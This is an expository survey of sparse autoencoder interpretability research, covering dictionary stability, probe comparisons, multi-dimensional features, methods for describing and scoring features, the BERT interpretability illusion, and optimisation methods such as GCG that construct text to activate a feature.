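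The soft-frozen version accounts for most of this near-tie, but it is less random than it may seem. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about ±0.02 with any particular feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that starting point. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests, explaining only 58% to 60% of the variance with JumpReLU and scoring 0.57 to 0.63 on editing with BatchTopK.

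On concept detection, even a BatchTopK SAE with fixed random directions matched the trained one at one sparsity setting, where both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance. The interpretability result is also less surprising than it seems, because the passages that activate a latent depend on the encoder, and both versions with restricted decoders had encoders that were free to learn. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

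### No single right dictionary

Early researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a complete set of a model's true features, none of which could be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested both ideas by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE into it, a procedure called stitching. Adding a latent whose cosine similarity to every existing latent was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one for "make sure". Adding a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

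Larger SAEs also split information that smaller ones already capture across more latents. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

The sparsity penalty can also merge features. Suppose a model represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). An SAE with separate latents for blue and square must activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41, which lowers the penalty. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to represent every combination, but in an SAE with nine latents, the penalty favours learning one for each combination.

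To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and because they come from another SAE, they may not be the basic units either. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

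Even SAEs of the same size learn different latents when they start from different random values. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents had a unique match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in a second run on the same model.

More training data improves agreement between SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as a match only if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matches rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with far less data, so it is weak evidence that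 the latents have stabilized.

Weaker matches can be misleading. In one pair with a cosine of around 0.5, the small-data latent responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents had the same position in both dictionaries, so some of the agreement may come from shared starting values rather than from the data.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The unstable latents also span similar subspaces in different runs. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might cover the same plane with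 (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), even though no direction in one has a cosine above 0.8 with any in the other. This suggests that the SAEs find something real in the model, though a label on one of those four directions might describe only an arbitrary choice of axes.

A latent can also be unreliable within a single SAE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. Common latents nearly always did. Rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active latents per token, but only 50% when it allowed 128. Raising the limit improved the reconstruction, but it also activated many latents that were only just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could turn them off. A modified training objective recovered about nine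 percentage points. Some rare latents may respond to wording rather than meaning, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

If latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce or noisy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe only on those. They compared this with five ordinary methods trained on the full activations, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

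The researchers then tried every available method on each task and kept whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they kept an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new test data fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

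Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues think may be due to a weak baseline. When SAE probes could use every token of a text and ordinary probes could use only the last one, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

A latent can be narrower than its label suggests. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English passages, but a reader would probably have assumed it applied to any language.

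SAE probes have a built-in disadvantage because the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that probing is only a proxy for general usefulness, and that even a dictionary of true features might improve probes only slightly.

### Discovery without labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. To detect basketball players or steer towards the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher must name the concept first, and there are many good alternatives to SAEs once the concept is named. An SAE is more useful when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

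To study which headlines get clicks, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on representations of headlines, find the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them from the passages that activate them. Some latents found in headlines represent protests, "how to" instructions and economic inequality. The same approach can show what a language model represents as it works, for instance after it has written the first line of a poem.

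Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the mismatched labels turned out to be wrong, and a vote of three language models rejected 25% of a sample of the labels. The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences, but logistic regression had also picked out mislabeled sentences. An SAE can still separate several properties that distinguish the same two classes, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction for each set of labels.

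The defence is strongest when researchers can check a discovery without the SAE. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, researchers can test this on new headlines, and it hardly matters whether a second SAE would have found the same latent. A claim about the language model itself is harder to check. If a latent labelled "rabbit" is active while a model plans a rhyme, researchers still have to show that changing the latent changes the rhyme. The editing results for partly random SAEs suggest that even this may not prove that the latent is one of the model's own units.

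In a search through thousands of latents, some will also appear related to an outcome by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents that preserve their correlations with one another but have no connection to the outcome. A latent passes only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. Of the 512 most active latents in a small model, 129 passed as predictors of sentiment in film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. A latent for French text would fail this test but could still be a good feature, although Enkhbayar describes the latents that failed as noise or spurious correlation.

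### Features that need more than one direction

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but a model may need several directions to represent one property. In the best-known case, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines when a feature is truly multi-dimensional. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with directions for different dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are active together and knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

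An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, but it tends to split the circle into separate latents. Activations can't be negative, so covering a circle of radius 1 with two perpendicular axes takes four latents, one for each end of each axis. A day at an angle of 51° then needs two active latents with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to 1.40. If each day has its own latent, that day needs only one active latent at strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per day, and a researcher who inspects the latents one at a time would find detectors for Monday, Tuesday and so on, with no sign of the circle.

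Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping latents whose directions have high cosine similarity. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions, but they fall into the same group because Tuesday and Wednesday link them. The researchers then rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one group and plotted them with principal component analysis. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

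An SAE may use much of its dictionary to break up curved features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained only on points on a circle, whose loss kept falling as latents were added, until there were dozens. If common curved features take up latents in this way, an SAE may never learn rarer features.

Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. SAEs mostly captured these curves badly. Some latents covered one stretch of a curve, others covered several, and many overlapped. The researchers recommend looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and interpreting each group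 as a whole.

They argue that this explains several of the method's failures. Different runs can divide the same curve at different points, which would make latents hard to reproduce. Steering with one latent pushes an activation in a straight line off the curve, which could be why it often works poorly. This explanation is plausible for properties that vary continuously, but it is hard to see how it would apply to the latent for living rooms that failed in French. Dividing a curve may also do little harm in some cases. If natural text uses only seven points on the weekday circle, seven latents would describe most of what the model does with the circle.

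### Text that unfolds in time

A standard SAE processes each token's activation separately, and its training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with this loss is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at every other position, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout the text.

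Activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B fit neither assumption. They vary in more independent ways as context builds up, so a limit on active latents that suits the tenth token may be too tight for the five-hundredth. They also overlap with earlier activations. Up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay in the space spanned by the activations of the preceding 500 tokens, while 500 random directions would cover only about 22% for Gemma.

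Lubana and colleagues propose a Temporal SAE that splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes the rest. Trained on Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed web text as well as the best standard SAE; both explained 79% of the variance.

To see what each method captures, the researchers split the activations for simple stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, then measured how closely each method's output resembled each part.

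| Output | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal SAE, predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal SAE, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In one story, the predicted part grouped tokens by event, while a standard SAE grouped them largely by word, putting the "and" of one event with the "and" of another. Unlike the standard SAEs, the predicted part also related words in a way that fits the correct reading of sentences that mislead a reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb.

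Some of this separation follows from the design, because anything computed by averaging over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. The predicted part has no sparsity penalty, so it does not reduce to a short list of latents that a person could label. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different method with the same name, which keeps the sparse dictionary and adds a loss term that encourages one group of latents to stay similar from one token to the next. The remaining latents can change with each token.

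## Describing a feature from the passages that activate it

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed directions. The usual way to name one is to find the passages that activate it most strongly and work out what they share. This is the text version of looking at the photographs that most strongly activate a feature in an image model. The method can be applied to any direction, including a latent, a single neuron or a concept vector.

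### From a corpus to a description

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record how active the direction is at every token.
2. Collect the passages with the highest activations.
3. Mark the tokens where the direction is active.
4. Have a person or a second language model, called the explainer, write a short description of what the marked tokens share.
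5. Score the description on passages that the explainer has not seen.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for SAE latents. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. They marked the active tokens with double angle brackets and listed their activation strengths after each passage. In one example from the explainer's instructions, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

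### Scoring a description

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring. A language model receives only the description and some passages, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

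Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge classifies whether they fit the description. For a latent described as responding to American football positions, the judge should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

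Suppose an explainer has described a latent as "places at the water's edge". The table gives invented results for ten passages, with one token per passage to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Passage | True activation | Predicted activation | Judge's answer in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fished from the *bank* | 10 | 10 | yes |
| They fished from the *shore* | 8 | 8 | yes |
| We walked along the *beach* | 6 | 8 | yes |
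| She filled the *kettle* | 4 | 0 | no |
| It *rained* all night | 2 | 0 | no |
| The shop sells *beach* towels | 0 | 4 | yes |
| They borrowed from the *bank* | 0 | 0 | no |
| They repaid the *loan* | 0 | 0 | no |
| He studied in the *library* | 0 | 0 | no |
| The train was *late* | 0 | 0 | no |

Both columns average 3. The products of the deviations add up to 122, and the squared deviations add up to 130 for the true activations and 154 for the predictions. The simulation score is therefore 122/√(130 × 154), or 0.86. In detection, the judge is right about seven of the ten passages, for a score of 70%. The correlation is high because the description is right about the strongest activations, which affect it most. But the latent seems to respond to water in general, and the description doesn't cover the kettle or the rain. If the test had left out those two weaker passages, the judge would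 have been right about seven of eight.

Most of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions. SAE latents are easier to describe. In one test by Paulo and colleagues, on latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 76% in fuzzing and 74% in detection, compared with 51% for randomly assigned descriptions.

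People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would have cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

Comparing a description's fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with it. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% in fuzzing but only 43% in detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but verbs like "is" appear in almost any passage, and the description did not specify which contexts activate the latent.

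### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A description can fit every passage the explainer saw and still be wrong, because the passages all came from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT's last layer. They represented each sentence by the activation at a special token BERT places at the start, and sorted the sentences by the value of one neuron.

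In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out or handing over objects, such as a document from a briefcase. Someone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on the collection.

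Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
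| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in the top passages is weak evidence that a direction has a particular meaning.

The researchers give three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Suppose two numbers represent each sentence, where the first is the neuron's value and the second separates Quora from Wikipedia. A question about a song might be at (3, 5) and a sentence about a battle at (3, −5). Both have an activation of 3, but their cosine similarity is −0.47, so they have little else in common.

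Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction often come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. These two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern, but the overlap was small with or without a pattern (0.026 against 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1). This is fairly weak support for their conclusion that the patterns come mainly from such clusters.

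The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there, as their disagreements over random sentences suggest. Unusual sentences also contributed. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

The study used one vector per sentence from an older model, so it doesn't show how often SAE latents have the same problem. But scoring a description on held-out passages from the same collection wouldn't detect the problem, because the description would fit those passages too. As one safeguard, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks that each neuron's top passages come from at least two parts of a mixed text collection, though it doesn't examine weaker activations.

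### Sampling across activation levels

The illusion arises partly because showing only the top passages hides how the text changes as the activation rises. If neuron 221 represented songs, sentences about songs should become steadily more common from the lowest activations to the highest. If they appear only at the highest activations, the neuron may just happen to point towards a cluster of them.

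Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a version of this check with single words. They divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's value and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell at every step. A random order would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed one. Only about 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most trends in one collection did not hold in all the others. Sampling across activation levels can reveal patterns that exist only at the extreme, but it takes several collections to find those that exist only in one kind of text.

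Paulo and colleagues found that, on average, descriptions written from passages across the whole range of activations scored higher than those written from the top passages alone. For one latent, the top passages led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. That description scored 80% in fuzzing and 74% in detection. Passages from the whole range led to a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 95% and 93%. The latent may simply respond to words containing "buff", which would be hard to tell from the top passages alone.

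A wider sample can also hide a pattern. For another latent, the top passages produced a description about food and leftovers that scored 89% on both tests. The wider sample produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 57% and 54%, close to chance. Weak activations may be noise or may belong to a different meaning, and an explainer that has to cover every passage in one sentence tends to write something too general.

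One remedy is to give a feature more than one description. Feldhus and Kopf describe a method, PRISM, that does this and measures how similar the descriptions are. If they are similar, the feature probably has one meaning. Feldhus and Kopf also suggest that a feature could represent different things at different activation strengths, which a single description would not distinguish.

Researchers now often show the explainer passages with both strong and weak activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also changes the scoring. The judge predicts the latent's activation level for each text, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels. In the water example, a description would score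 lower if it led the judge to place the kettle and the rain at the same level as the loan.

### Passages that should activate a feature but don't

Passages that activate a latent cannot show which similar passages leave it inactive. A latent might activate only on harmful requests but on just half of them, and its top passages would look the same as those of a latent that activates on all of them. Detection rarely exposes these missed cases, because the inactive passages it uses are random and seldom relate to the description.

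In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 activating passages for each latent and cut each passage to the active token plus ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten similar passages without seeing a description of the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it, so a latent that activates on seven of the ten scores 0.7.

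The main test used an SAE with about one million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 latents tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

GPT-4.1 mini might have written poor imitations, so the researchers checked 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate their latents. People compared each one with the original passages without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent, and rated only one failure "unrelated". So the latents were missing text that looked relevant to human readers. A latent could still be responding consistently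 to some property that neither the people nor GPT-4.1 mini detected.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline also appeared in smaller tests of seven SAE designs. These averages are probably too high for latents in general, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the million-latent ones.

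### Describing what a feature does to the output

The methods so far describe what activates a feature, which may differ from how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. It takes both observations to suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

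They tested two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the model's output, neither of which requires searching a corpus. One applies the unembedding to the feature's direction, as the logit lens does to an activation, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

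They compared these with descriptions from top passages on two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it continued prompts such as "I think". A judge then read the description and three sets of continuations, one from amplifying that feature and two from amplifying others, and had to pick the set that matched the description. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

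Descriptions from top passages did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining them usually worked best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10%. The researchers also compared the two kinds of description for 100 latents. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was either more general or added a different aspect of the feature.

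The output side can also help when there are no top passages. Some latents look "dead" because they never activate on the corpus that researchers search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made prompts from the output tokens and descriptions of such latents in Gemma 2 2B. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Many of the residual-stream latents were therefore not dead, and the corpus had lacked the text to activate them. The approach can describe only what vocabulary tokens can express, so it would probably fail for a feature that tracks position in a sentence.

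Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model output words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. A poor score on passages may therefore mean that the researcher should be describing the feature's effect on the output instead of the passages that activate it. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that investigates both, revises its descriptions, and reuses what worked on earlier features.

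### How reliable the scores are

Researchers often use description scores to compare SAEs, so it matters whether the scores depend on the latents or on the test setup. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, using Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. Together, these choices affected the scores more than SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and SAE design for less than 7%.

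The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfect and values below 0.5 are poor. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its reliability reached 0.75 and 0.85 on the two models when only the explainer changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the passages changed. The reliability of fuzzing never exceeded 0.35, even when the researchers only reworded the description. This is surprising because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study. The low values may arise because most features had similar fuzzing scores, so small random changes were enough to reorder them.

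Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features. On Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four different text collections. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same collection, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, and the same was true for simulation scores. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features from a single run may therefore be choosing features that scored high mostly by chance.

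Test passages can also reveal the correct answer without the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. For GPT-2 latents, the software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule based only on the number of marks in a passage and the number that inactive passages received was right 96.9% of the time. The language-model judges, which read the description, were right 83.8% of the time.

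When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to 49.9%, but a Llama judge's accuracy hardly changed. The rule's earlier accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the judges were counting marks. Chen concludes that a high score on data where the marks differ is weak evidence for a description, but finds no proof that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

Simulation has a related weakness, because researchers usually mix top passages with random ones. On 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had described, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. Predicting each passage's true average activation at every token would score 0.29 without identifying which words matter. One control is to repeat the test with descriptions swapped between features. On windows of text cut at random points, a commercial model called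 Jev scored 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with swapped ones, which shows that it used their content.

The test is stricter when the inactive passages are harder to distinguish from the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes some inactive passages in which a latent with a similar direction is active. In the water example, a passage mentioning "beach towels" is a more useful test than one about a late train, because only a precise description would exclude the towels.

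### Reading passages and looking at images

Passages take much longer to inspect than images. Ten 32-token passages contain roughly 240 words, which take about a minute to read at an ordinary pace. The 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer would take about four minutes. In the occlusion experiment with image models, people typically completed a whole trial in four to nine seconds. The reading times are estimates and exclude the time needed to work out what the passages share.

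Marked tokens, like a heatmap on a photograph, show only where a feature is active. The cause may be an earlier, unmarked word, as when "fished" determines the sense of "bank". Even with a good description, a language model can have trouble predicting where the feature will be active. Paulo and colleagues report a latent for web addresses containing search terms. Its description scored 97% in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, because the judge could recognise a marked address but could not predict which parts of it were active. By contrast, people in the click test on images could usually find the more active part of a new photograph.

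Agreement between people is harder to compare across studies. In the BERT study, two annotators disagreed only 8% of the time about whether a neuron's top sentences had a pattern, but they could agree that there was a pattern without naming the same one. The image study by Colin and colleagues compared the annotators' descriptions, which is a stricter test. The BERT annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

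## Constructing text that activates a feature

Researchers have also tried to adapt feature visualisation from images to text. They construct a prompt (a short text given to the model) that activates a chosen direction as strongly as possible, rather than searching a corpus for such text. The prompt explains that direction, not a single activation or a similarity structure.

### From pixels to words

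Gradient ascent needs small steps, which discrete tokens don't allow. The embedding table partly solves this, because looking up a token is the same as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. The numbers in the list can vary smoothly, so the model's input can be a blend of 60% "horse" and 40% "motorbike", but it is difficult to turn the blend back into a single token at the end.

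Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used a technique called the Gumbel-softmax trick to make the blend settle. Each position in the text has a set of weights q over the vocabulary, which add up to 1. The model receives the average of the word embeddings under the adjusted weights

p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

Here g is random noise, which lets the search try different words, and τ is a temperature that starts high and slowly falls. Without the noise, three words with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first word's weight would rise to 0.994.

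Poerner and colleagues tested this on two small recurrent networks, an older design that processes one word after another, both trained on 566,435 image captions. The constructed five-word texts activated neurons more strongly than the best texts from the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best text from the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The constructed text "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32 and includes motorbikes, which the captions had not suggested.

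Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, found the same trick unreliable on BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, yet the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one case, "hands" was the best word for a position, but its weight in the blend was low, and the falling temperature eliminated it. The search could then choose only among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so a blend close to "for" gave little indication that the search was near a good answer.

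### Vectors that are not words

One response is to drop the requirement that the result be a word. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) let the weights take any value and studied the resulting vector in BERT's embedding space. They did this for 924 neurons, using an input of one artificial word.

The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. But the vectors did not resemble real words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word embedding was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

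Baeumel and colleagues probably go too far when they conclude that single neurons do not encode words, on the grounds that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. BERT never receives the vectors that produce an activation of 42.5 in normal use, so that figure may be poor evidence of what a neuron does with language. The researchers mention that the vectors could be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network, as unregularised images do in vision models.

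They also tested whether the method could recover a known word. For each of 100 words, they selected the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one vector for the whole group. The nearest word to this vector was the original word in 67% of cases, but never when they used groups of ten neurons. The method can therefore recover a word from enough neurons, although the researchers had used the word to choose those neurons. They suggest that the neurons did not encode the word in the other 33% of cases, but the search may have failed instead.

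Nearest words can also mislead when the vectors come from prompt training. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) discusses vectors that researchers train to replace a written instruction. Earlier work found that the tokens nearest to these vectors are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task.

### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods use real tokens throughout and rely on the gradient only to decide which ones to try. The basic method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

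1. Start with a prompt, often of random tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at each position.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the activation at each position.
4. Pick a position at random and sample replacements from the most promising tokens.
5. Run the model on each new prompt, keep the best one, and repeat.

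If g is the gradient at one position, replacing a token with embedding a by one with embedding b changes the activation by an estimated (b − a) · g. Suppose g is (0, 0.6, 0.8) at the word "bank", whose embedding is (2, 2, 1). Replacing it with "shore", whose embedding is (−1, 2, 2), should raise the activation by 0.8, and replacing it with "loan", whose embedding is (2, −1, −2), should lower it by 4.2. These estimates are exact only for very small changes, and swapping a word is a large change, so the method has to run the model on each candidate.

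GCG has no reason to prefer ordinary language, so its prompts usually mix languages, punctuation and word fragments. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a term for fluency. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where f(t) is the activation for a prompt t of n tokens and p is the probability a language model gives each token. C is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. A token with a probability of 2% contributes 3.9 to the sum.

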